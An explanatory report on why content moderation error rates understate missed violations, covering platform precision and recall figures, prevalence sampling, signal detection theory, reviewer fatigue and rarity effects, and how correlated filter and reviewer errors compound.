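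The 8% is only eight comments, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% by chance alone. Some of the eight are also probably the researchers' own mistakes. The researchers were not trained reviewers, and they saw only the comment, while Google's reviewers had seen the page and the rest of the conversation. Thomas and colleagues thought that many of the cleared comments were offensive without quite breaking a rule, and they kept the reviewers' verdicts as the correct answers for the rest of their work. The 8% could also be too low, because a comment in coded language that fooled the reviewer would probably have fooled the researchers too, and would then count as agreement.

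The 8% figure is the share of cleared comments that break a rule, not the miss rate, which is the share of rule-breaking comments that reviewers clear. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 comments, and 8% of their "harmless" verdicts and 2% of their "violating" verdicts are wrong. If they clear 500 comments, they miss 40 violations and catch 490, a recall of 92%. If they clear 900, they miss 72 and catch 98, a recall of 58%. A review queue full of unfounded user reports would be closer to the second case.

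### What Meta's precision figures count

Meta first published a global precision figure in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. The 2026 figures given earlier, about 91% and 92%, are similar for Facebook and somewhat higher for Instagram.

Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure measures the same errors as a share of all posts rather than of removals. Meta removed less than 1% of posts, and about one removal in ten was a mistake. If people made 200 billion posts in a quarter, 0.1% would still be 200 million wrongful removals.

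Like precision, this second figure leaves out misses. A scam that a reviewer wrongly cleared counts among the more than 99.9% of posts that Meta did not wrongly remove. Both figures also cover all removals, including those that software made alone, so they don't show how accurate reviewers are.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of that year, gives an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. The combined rate is lower than that for any single language, probably because it also covers other automated actions, such as the 105 million Facebook accounts that software closed. Meta warns that it reverses some actions that weren't errors and doesn't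 reverse every error.

Meta also writes that it regularly audits random samples of its reviewers' decisions, so it presumably has an internal estimate of how often they are wrong. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* recounts that in 2019 a group of experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated judgements. Facebook objected that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics, although it already used them internally. Meta's precision figures now meet part of that request, but they don't separate human decisions from automated ones.

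### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by official EU language. The reporting templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) define these indicators as accuracy, precision and recall, again only for automated systems. For reviewers, the largest platforms must report staffing and language expertise, so a platform could comply without revealing how many violations its reviewers miss.

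The first reports on the new templates cover the second half of 2025. Besides the recall of 0.52 for Facebook mentioned earlier, Trujillo and colleagues list 0.73 for Instagram, 0.87 for LinkedIn, 0.93 for Pinterest, 0.938 for TikTok, 0.95 for Snapchat and 0.987 for X. The platforms don't seem to be counting the same thing, so these figures are weak evidence that Facebook has one of the worst filters or X one of the best.

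TikTok reported that its software had a precision of 0.976, a recall of 0.938 and an accuracy of 0.918. The precision and recall imply about 25 false alarms and 66 misses for every 1,000 correct removals. If the test set contained only those 1,091 items, the error rate would be 8.3%, almost the same as the 8.2% implied by the accuracy figure. Harmless videos that the software correctly left alone would have lowered the error rate, so, allowing for rounding, the test set can have included hardly any. Nearly everything in it broke a rule, which is not true of the videos on TikTok.

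TikTok probably counted only violations it had already found. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the same six months, the same figure TikTok gave as recall. If TikTok calculated recall this way, a video that fooled both the software and the reviewers wouldn't lower it.

Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of items. Its precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.95 would allow an error rate of at most about 10.5%, but its accuracy of 0.84 implies 16%. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several systems. Definitions also seem to change between reports. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, just before the templates applied, and the next report gave 91.8%. The drop looks more like a change in counting than a decline in the software.

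### When the person who reported a post complains

Facebook publishes one count of missed violations. If somebody reports a post and Facebook leaves it up, that person can ask for another review. In the EU, Meta received 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary Facebook posts in the first half of 2025 and removed 190,252 items as a result, about 10%. People who appealed the removal of their own posts won about 35% of the time.

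When Facebook reconsidered its first decisions, it concluded that they had missed roughly 190,000 violations. That figure depends on who complains, and some of the first decisions may have been automated, so it isn't a miss rate. It also shows little about disguised content because, as with other appeals, someone has to see through the disguise before they can complain.

When people complained about decisions on advertisements and other business content, the second review led Meta to remove 803 items from 306,193 complaints, about 0.3%. The second review may tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, as it would with a cloaked ad that shows every checker the same innocent shop. It is also possible that the first decisions were nearly always right, though that is hard to believe given Meta's internal estimates of scam advertising.

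### Why misses are harder to count than false alarms

To estimate precision, the share of removals that were correct, a platform has people label a random sample of its removals. If precision is around 90%, about 860 labels will give an estimate within two percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. Misses are among everything the platform left up. If one in 1,000 of those items breaks a rule, a random sample of 860 will contain fewer than one violation on average.

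Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, examine this cost. They aim for an estimate within 20% of the true value, with 95% confidence. For a simple random sample, the standard formula for the number of labels is

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of violations in the material left up. At one in 1,000, this comes to about 96,000 labels. With an estimate of its misses, the platform can then calculate recall.

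Wei and colleagues used 1.7 million news comments that people had already labelled for toxicity to test a way of estimating what share of toxic comments a filter catches. A simple keyword filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones. To estimate that share with fewer labels, they had software sort the remaining comments by how toxic they seemed, then sampled most heavily from the groups where the answer was least certain. This reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. Poor sorting makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because a person labels every sampled comment, though the method assumes those labels are correct.

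### Measuring prevalence

Prevalence is the share of views that went to violating content. A platform can estimate it without tracking individual decisions, by sampling what users saw and having someone label the sample. In a 2019 explanation of the method, Facebook compared it to measuring air pollution.

Facebook gave four reasons why users see violating content: the platform finds it only after people have seen it, people see it while it waits for review, the platform reviews it but wrongly leaves it up, or the platform never detects it. Prevalence combines all four, so it could rise because reviews are slower or because more decisions are wrong, and the figure alone can't show which.

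Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has measured the prevalence of policy-violating content every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Because violations are rare, Pinterest samples more heavily where it expects to find them, then corrects for this in its estimate.

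Each pin gets a weight, which in the simplest version is its number of views that day multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's automated filters. Pins without a score can get the day's median. A pin's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the total weight of all pins. An LLM then judges each sampled pin from its images and text, using a description of the policy that experts have reviewed. The estimate is

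prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

where the sums run over the sampled pins, C is a pin's views, and Y is 1 if the LLM judges it violating and 0 if not. Dividing by p undoes the deliberate tilt. A pin that was 50 times as likely to enter the sample as another with the same views counts one-fiftieth as much.

Suppose 100,000 pins all have the same number of views. Of the 1,000 pins with high risk scores, 300 break a rule, and so do 198 of the other 99,000. The true prevalence is 0.498%, so a simple random sample of 1,000 pins would contain about five violations. If high-scoring pins are instead 99 times as likely to be chosen, about half the sample comes from each group, with about 150 violations among the high-scoring pins and one among the others. The violation rates in the two groups are then 30% and 0.2%. Weighting these rates by each group's share of views, 1% and 99%, gives 0.30%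 + 0.198% = 0.498%, which matches the true prevalence.

The second part of that sum depends on a single pin, though. If the sample contains no low-scoring violation, the estimate drops to 0.30%, and if it contains two, it rises to about 0.70%. Well-disguised pins will often have low scores, which puts them in the most sparsely sampled group. Over many days these fluctuations average out. Dobi and colleagues also use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area they describe. In practice, adding the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as they were with weighting by views alone.

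Pinterest's approach has an advantage over studying removals or complaints because every pin that anyone views has some chance of selection, so a violation that fools the filter can still be counted. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, which suggests reports alone are a poor guide to how much harm people see. They don't publish Pinterest's prevalence figures for sensitive policies.

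### What the labellers don't recognise

A sampled item counts as a violation only if it looks harmful to whoever labels it. If 1.0% of views are of violating content and labellers recognise only half of those, the reported prevalence is 0.5%, ignoring false alarms. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would still centre on 0.5%.

There is a standard correction for labelling errors, which Dobi and colleagues include as an option:

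true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the labeller's recall and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks as violating. With r = 0.5 and f = 0, a measured 0.5% is correctly adjusted to 1.0%. But Pinterest has to estimate r by testing the LLM on items that its policy experts have labelled. If the experts don't recognise a disguised pin, they label it harmless, and the test counts the LLM as correct when it does the same. The estimate of r might then be 0.9, and the corrected figure would be only 0.56%. Pinterest prefers not to correct its main figure and monitors the two error rates separately. It found the LLM about as accurate as its human reviewers, but that isn't reassuring if both overlook the same pins.

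Disguised content can therefore lower measured harm without lowering actual harm. Suppose labellers recognise 90% of plain violations and 10% of disguised ones:

| | Views that are violating | Share of these that are disguised | Measured prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.82% |
| Year 2 | 1.0% | 50% | 0.50% |
| Year 3 | 1.2% | 70% | 0.41% |

Over these three invented years, views of harmful content rise by a fifth while the published figure halves. A platform could easily take the lower figure as proof that its enforcement was working.

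Real figures also change when reviewers label differently. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflows, which affected how staff labelled the samples. Using the midpoints of those ranges, staff labelled about 50% more views as violating than before. If users were seeing the same things and the new labels are right, the earlier labelling had caught only about two-thirds of the violating views. However, the increase was only about 35 views in every 100,000, so a tiny rise in false alarms could explain some of it. Coded language should be harder to spot than nudity, which is fairly visible.

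Meta had described the same effect a quarter earlier, for nudity and graphic violence on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook. Better labelling made its published results look worse, which gives any company judged by those results a reason not to improve its labelling.

Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that rise may come from the change in measurement.

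### Random mistakes and mistakes that someone seeks out

The same miss rate can describe very different situations. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 violating posts, and reviewers on both miss 100 of them. On the first platform the misses are random, because a reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking any post. On the second, reviewers catch all 900 crude posts and miss all 100 disguised ones. Each platform then has equally skilled colleagues check every post that the first reviewers cleared:

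| | Random misses | Disguised content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts the first reviewers miss | 100 | 100 |
| Misses that the check finds | 90 | 0 |
| Miss rate the platform would calculate | 9% | 0% |
| Violating posts still up afterwards | 10 | 100 |

The second platform has ten times as many violating posts but a perfect score. Real platforms make both kinds of error, and the usual figures mostly measure the random kind. Google's 8% and Facebook's 190,252 removals consist of violations that a reviewer could recognise on a second look.

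Random misses are also spread evenly among the people who break the rules. On the first platform, every seller of banned goods can expect to lose nine posts in ten. On the second, only sellers who disguise their posts keep them up, so the others have a strong reason to copy them. If half of the 900 crude posts were disguised next time, reviewers would miss 550 posts instead of 100, although their skill hadn't changed. Last quarter's miss rate can therefore be a very poor forecast when misses come from disguise, even if it would be a fair one for random errors.

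Finding the second platform's misses requires people who know something the reviewers don't. Pinterest's experts know the policy better than an ordinary reviewer does, but that wouldn't necessarily help them understand a teenager's slang or a pun about a Croatian village. A platform could ask people from the intended audience, or people who have already lost money to a scam, to label part of the random sample. The difference between their labels and the staff's would give a rough idea of how much the usual figure leaves out.

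## What do speed, fatigue and rarity do to a reviewer's judgement?

A reviewer who could work out a coded caption in five minutes may clear it if the job allows only fifteen seconds. Reviewers often have about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision, and some make thousands in a shift (Spence and DeMarco, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, 2025). *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 700 to 2,000 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift with no breaks, that would leave about 41 seconds for each item at the low end and 14 at the high end. Both papers take their figures from earlier research and journalism, so current workloads may differ.

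Companies also set accuracy targets. Lewitzka and colleagues mention one of 98%, which would allow 40 mistakes in a day of 2,000 items. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) report reviewers' complaint that having their accuracy constantly measured puts as much pressure on them as a quota does.

Time pressure can also affect which items get attention. *Judgement call* (2025), a news article about moderators' working conditions, quotes a researcher, Ms Chatterjee, who watched moderators work over shared screens. They prioritised content they could assess quickly and left more complex cases waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. A well-disguised post looks like a quick case, but if the disguise is slightly odd and makes the reviewer hesitate, the post is left waiting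 with the complex cases.

Checking a few items properly wouldn't take up much of a shift, but the reviewer has to know which items need it. Spending two extra minutes on each of 20 items, out of 2,000, would take 40 minutes, about 8% of an eight-hour day.

### Two reasons for a miss

A reviewer can miss a violation because it looks harmless, or because it looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to act on. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these two causes.

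The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how likely it is to break a rule, pictured as a number on a scale. Impressions vary, so some harmless items look bad and some violations look innocent. Suppose the impressions from harmless items form a bell curve centred on 0 and those from violations form one centred on 2, both with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres measured in spreads, which is 2 in this example.

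The reviewer also needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and judges everything above it to be a violation. With the criterion at 1, the reviewer catches 84% of violations and wrongly removes 16% of harmless items. If the reviewer demands more evidence and moves the criterion to 2, they wrongly remove almost no harmless items but catch only 50% of violations, even though violations look as distinct as before.

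A disguise reduces sensitivity instead. Suppose it moves the centre of the violations from 2 to 1:

| Criterion | Harmless items removed | Plain violations caught | Disguised violations caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 84% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 16% |

With the criterion at 2, the disguise cuts the share of violations the reviewer catches from 50% to 16%. Lowering the criterion to 0 would raise that share to 84%, but the reviewer would then remove half of all harmless posts. If the disguise were perfect, both curves would be centred on 0, and the reviewer would remove violations and harmless posts at the same rate.

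Researchers can't observe impressions directly, so they work backwards from the share of violations that people catch, H, and the share of harmless items that they wrongly flag, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the halfway point between the two curves. In the example, moving the cut-off from 1 to 2 raises c from 0 to 1, while d′ stays at 2.

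In the case of the Knin cartoon, the reviewers' apparent demand for an explicit comparison looks more like a strict criterion than poor sensitivity.

### Why an accuracy target can increase misses

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 judges 1,000 items, of which 120 are plain violations. With the criterion at 1, the reviewer misses 19 violations and wrongly removes 140 harmless items, so 84% of the verdicts are correct. Raising the criterion to 2 increases accuracy to 92%, because the reviewer wrongly removes only 20 harmless items, but it also roughly triples the missed violations, to 60.

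If p is the share of items that break a rule, the cut-off that gives this reviewer the most correct verdicts is

1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

Suppose a reviewer rates how harmful each item looks and removes those above a cutoff. Ratings are normally distributed with the same spread for every kind of item, but plain violations average two standard deviations above harmless items and disguised ones average one. The cutoff that gives the most correct decisions on harmless items and plain violations is 1 standard deviation above the harmless average when half the items are violations, about 2 when 12% are, and 3.3 when only 1% are. With a cutoff of 3.3, the reviewer catches about 10% of plain violations and about 1% of disguised ones, but is still right about 99% of all items because almost all of them are harmless.

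The formula gives equal weight to misses and false alarms. A company could count misses more heavily, which would lower the best cut-off. Some evidence suggests that people respond to such incentives. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weaken but don't remove the tendency to miss rare targets.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Much of the evidence comes from searches for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

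*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews how people search when targets are rare. They look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, even without time pressure. They also raise fewer false alarms, as they would with a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found the same effect with moving scenes. They showed people clips from dashboard cameras, each a third of a second long, and asked whether there was a hazard, such as an animal in the road or a car braking suddenly. People learned after every clip whether they had been right. Sixteen people did the task once with hazards in half of the clips and once with hazards in 4% of them:

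| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards missed | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.24 | 0.99 |

People could tell rare hazards from ordinary traffic about as well as common ones, and the small difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. But they wanted more evidence before reporting a hazard when hazards were rare. Another group, who could correct their answers, still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones, so careless button-pressing doesn't explain the result.

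Kosovicheva and colleagues then tested 32 more people at lower rates. Participants missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one, and 56.9% when 1% did. The 1% session had only five hazards among 500 clips, so each person's miss rate is rough, but the average follows the same pattern. Half of the participants had read a warning about the effect and an instruction to look out for rare hazards. This made no significant difference, although with 16 people in each half, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

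Other remedies have also done badly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets mixed in short bursts of trials in which targets were common and gave feedback during them, but it also produced more false alarms.

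Answering more slowly didn't help, which suggests that a longer time limit alone won't help a moderator who has become too reluctant to flag anything. More time should still help when the moderator can use it to find new evidence, such as the profile or the replies, which baggage screeners can't do with an image.

### Does rarity affect content reviewers in the same way?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the low-prevalence effect on professional content reviewers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) lists content policy violations among the rare events that people have to label, but its experiments use medical images.

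The best evidence that the effect occurs in real professional work is from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work, even though they were experts with strong reasons to be careful.

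Whether this carries over to moderation may depend on feedback. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling people after each clip whether they had been right, the effect of rarity disappeared. People missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, people may not realise how rare the targets are. In some experiments, they became more likely to report targets when they were rare. For instance, people sorting coloured patches into blue and purple began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue when blue became rare. A reviewer who gets little feedback might similarly start to see violations in harmless posts.

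But people can also learn that something is rare without getting feedback. In one experiment that Epping and colleagues analyse, students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The researchers told them what share was cancerous and gave no feedback during the main part of the experiment. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Reviewers aren't told how rare harmful posts are, but after seeing thousands of harmless ones they will have a fair idea.

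The students' results also show why second opinions may not help. A majority vote of seven students appeared to miss slightly more of the rare cancerous cells than one student did. If each person independently catches a target with probability q, a majority of three catches it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is less than q when q is below one half. With q at 48.9%, the majority would catch 48.3%. Because the cancerous cells were rare, most of the students tended towards the same wrong answer, and adding more students reinforced it.

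The kind of feedback reviewers get probably matters too. In another version of the road experiment, people heard only about the hazards they had missed. The effect shrank, and they missed 25.6% of rare hazards, compared with 16.1% of common ones. Reviewers of disguised content are likely to hear mainly about their false alarms, because appeals seldom reveal misses of this kind. That would give them a reason to demand more evidence. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect that drivers on real roads get similar feedback, because they mostly notice when they braked for nothing.

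It is also unclear whether the prevalence that matters is that of all violations or that of a particular disguise. Escalation and user reports make violations more common in a review queue than on the platform as a whole, so the rates of 1% to 4% in these experiments may be too low to represent many queues. But a particular disguise can be very rare even in a queue where a third of the posts break some rule. In the baggage research, adding common targets did not help people find more of the rare ones. By analogy, a reviewer who removes hundreds of openly abusive posts a day may be no better prepared for the one post that refers to an obscure village in Croatia.

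### Attention over a shift

Tiredness is another plausible cause of misses. Since the 1940s, laboratory experiments have found that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch for them. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review this research in *The vigilance decrement*, named after the usual term for the decline. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

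Some of this decline may come from people adopting a stricter criterion as they tire, rather than becoming less sensitive. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline is this change in criterion, caused by changes in motivation and effort. Suppose a reviewer had a d′ of 2 and a criterion that drifted from 1 to 2 over a shift. The reviewer would catch 84% of plain violations at the start and 50% by the end. They would also wrongly remove fewer harmless posts, so a company that checked only removals would conclude that its reviewers improved during the day.

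Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts four earlier real-world studies of declining vigilance, among more than 600 publications on the subject. Two studied radar operators and had conflicting results. One found a decline after 30 minutes for operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft, but it was a brief report that didn't give the number of participants. The other mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators. The remaining two studies looked at baggage security and breast screening, and none of the four involved content moderation.

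The laboratory tests also differ from most reviewing because they typically use signals that appear briefly and vanish, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A reported photograph does too, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can look again. Long videos are closer to the laboratory task, because an inattentive reviewer can miss a two-second violation unless they rewind.

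A platform could measure fatigue fairly easily by giving reviewers items with known answers at random times in the shift and comparing recall hour by hour. A later section discusses other uses for these planted items.

### Distress is a separate question

Much more research covers how the work affects reviewers' mental health. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. They found that 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 28.7% were exposed daily to content they found distressing. Those with daily exposure reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering.

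These are serious harms whether or not they affect accuracy, but the survey didn't measure accuracy. Its closest question was about the benefits of the company's wellbeing services, and a third of the moderators said these services made them more productive. People can be distressed and still make good decisions. Some may become more careful after seeing what a missed threat can lead to, while others may stop reading closely to protect themselves. The survey can't show which response is more common.

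Experiments on relieving distress have a similar gap. *Awe versus aww* tested whether looking at pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would make moderation less upsetting. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts. The researchers concluded that accumulated negative feelings probably cancelled out most of the benefit, and that people who had moderated for longer had a stronger negative experience. Because the content of the posts is known, a similar study could also measure misses and compare them with distress.

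Distress could affect the review of disguised content only indirectly, because a disguised post rarely upsets a reviewer who doesn't understand it. For example, a reviewer might clear the post too quickly because they are still upset by a beheading video they saw just before it.

### Seeing a false claim again

People also tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Reviewers may see the same false claim in dozens of posts. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested the effect on staff at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that moderates content for large technology firms.

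In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their shifts. Each rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a relative increase of 7.1%.

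Those percentages combine true and false headlines, and repetition raised belief in both by about the same amount. The moderators therefore didn't get noticeably worse at telling true from false. In signal detection terms, they shifted their criterion, so they needed more evidence before calling a headline false. Repetition added only 0.10 points on the six-point scale, while true headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones.

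Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy, first on 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Some participants rated the first 16 headlines for accuracy instead of interest. Repetition again made false headlines more believable to people who had rated interest, but not to those who had considered accuracy from the start.

The same remedy worked in a second experiment with 239 other moderators. Among the 134 who rated interest first, false headlines scored 0.09 points higher when repeated. Rating accuracy first, as the other 105 did, reduced the effect of repetition by 0.15 points, enough to remove it. The uncertainty range for that reduction is 0.02 to 0.28 points, so the true benefit might be slight.

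How this applies to a review queue is less clear, because reviewers don't rate posts for interest. Reviewers enforcing a rule against misinformation are already thinking about whether a claim is true, as the remedy asks people to do, so the effect may be weaker for them. It could be stronger for a reviewer who sees the same claim while checking for nudity or spam and later moves to a misinformation queue. The experiments also repeated each headline only once, within one session. Lin and colleagues cite research in which the effect grew with further repetition, and they suggest asking moderators about accuracy from time to time. They didn't test whether such reminders would still work after several months, when moderators might be answering them out of habit.

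A reviewer who sees a coded phrase a hundred times without learning its meaning might come to find it more ordinary, but this experiment couldn't test that because none of its headlines were in code.

### Blurred and grey images

Some companies let reviewers alter disturbing material before they look at it. Facebook, for instance, has offered settings that blur pictures, remove colour or mute sound. Altering the material in these ways could also hide evidence that it breaks the rules.

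Das and colleagues measured this trade-off with online workers, who each sorted nine images into categories such as nudity, graphic violence or safe content. Compared with a group that saw the images unaltered, accuracy was 11.5 percentage points lower in a group with a fixed medium blur and 26.9 points lower in a group with a fixed strong blur. Three other groups started with the strong blur but could remove it with a slider, by clicking, or by moving the mouse over part of the picture. They took about as long as the group that saw unaltered images, and their accuracy was not significantly different.

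The mouse-over version also seemed to make the work easier to bear. About 18% of its users agreed that the job would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unaltered images. But nobody in the study looked at more than nine images, and the researchers had excluded any that were hard to categorise.

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan describe how Google tried blur and greyscale on its own reviewers during live review work. The reviewers worked for two weeks with ordinary images and then two weeks with altered ones. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, the 76 who worked in greyscale reported more positive feelings afterwards, while the 37 with blurred images reported fewer and found the blur frustrating. Neither change affected negative feelings. Das and colleagues add that reviewers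 using greyscale could still flag the most violent images effectively.

Newer experiments cast doubt on the emotional benefit. Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people, few of whom had moderation experience, to see 32 images in their original form, blurred or in greyscale. The alterations had no significant effect on mood, anxiety or unwanted memories of the images. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent chose the originals, and half of them said they wanted to be accurate. People who chose altered images thought the alterations had helped them, but they fared no better on any of these measures. The alterations applied equally to every image, so the results don't rule out a benefit from the adjustable blur in the earlier study.

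The altered images didn't reduce accuracy either. People in the first experiment identified an average of 13.56 of the 14 clear violations with the original images, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 with greyscale. But this comparison could hardly have shown a large difference, because the researchers had chosen images that people recognised in every format and excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. They describe the accuracy check as exploratory.

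These studies mostly tested whether people could recognise obvious violence or nudity, which is still recognisable after a good deal of blurring. Disguised content often depends on a small detail. Greyscale would have removed the transgender flag's colours from the curtains in the Polish post, and those colours were the only sign of whom the joke was about. Muting the video of the empty bowl would have removed the song about wanting a perfect body. A reviewer can reverse either setting in a second, but has no reason to when the post looks harmless.

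## What happens to the whole system when reviewers are fooled?

When a reviewer clears a disguised post, the damage depends on the rest of the system, including how many such posts the automated filter sends to reviewers and what the platform does with their verdicts.

Suppose users upload 1,000 posts that break a rule. In an ordinary month, the filter removes 600 of them, escalates 300 and lets 100 through. Reviewers catch 90% of the escalated posts. The next month, the people behind the posts disguise them. The filter now removes only 100, escalates 600 and lets 300 through, and reviewers catch just 30% of what they get:

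| | Plain posts | Disguised posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter removes | 600 | 100 |
| Filter lets through | 100 | 300 |
| Filter escalates | 300 | 600 |
| Reviewers catch | 270 | 180 |
| Reviewers miss | 30 | 420 |
| Posts still up | 130 | 720 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the two failures combine. If the disguise had fooled only the filter, and reviewers still caught 90%, 360 posts would have stayed up. If it had fooled only the reviewers, 310 posts would have stayed up. Separately, the two failures add 230 and 180 posts to the original 130, a total of 410 more. Together they add 590, because the filter sends 300 more posts to reviewers just when reviewers have become much worse at recognising them.

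A calculation that treated the filter's and the reviewers' mistakes as unrelated would miss this. Some research on combining software with human experts has assumed their predictions are independent, but *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that other researchers have challenged the assumption.

The platform could lower its bottom threshold so that reviewers also see the 300 rule-breaking posts the filter let through. If a fifth of the posts in that range of scores break the rule, reviewers would read 1,500 posts to see those 300, and they would remove 90 of them. That is about 17 posts read for each one removed, compared with fewer than six if they caught 90% of the 300.

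### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a second reviewer checks every post the first one cleared, and can also remove posts. If the second reviewer has an independent 30% chance of recognising each violation, they catch 126 of the 420 violations the first one missed, and 594 posts stay up. If they miss exactly the same posts as the first reviewer, 720 stay up and the platform has paid for a second review that removed nothing.

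Most real cases should fall between these two. If each reviewer misses a share m of the violations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a post is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

When m is 0.7, 594 + 126ρ posts are still up, where ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. If ρ is 0, the reviewers miss posts independently, and if ρ is 1, they always miss the same posts.

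Reviewers' errors become correlated when the difficulty lies in the post. If 420 of the escalated posts used a code that no reviewer knew, and the other 180 used one that every reviewer knew, each reviewer would catch 30%, as in the independent case, but adding reviewers would not catch any more posts. The Knin cartoon, which reviewers cleared about 40 times, looks like the kind of post that every reviewer misses.

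Nobody seems to have published this correlation for reviewers of disguised content. The nearest figures come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a study in which researchers planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each of six AI systems found. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. In the invented example, those values would leave between 619 and 662 posts up, so a second review would still help, but less than if the two reviews were independent.

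People may be more varied than AI systems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of comments from different AI models made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs from different human reviewers. This is weak evidence about moderators, because scientists choose what to comment on, while moderators answer the same narrow question under the same written policy and may have had the same training.
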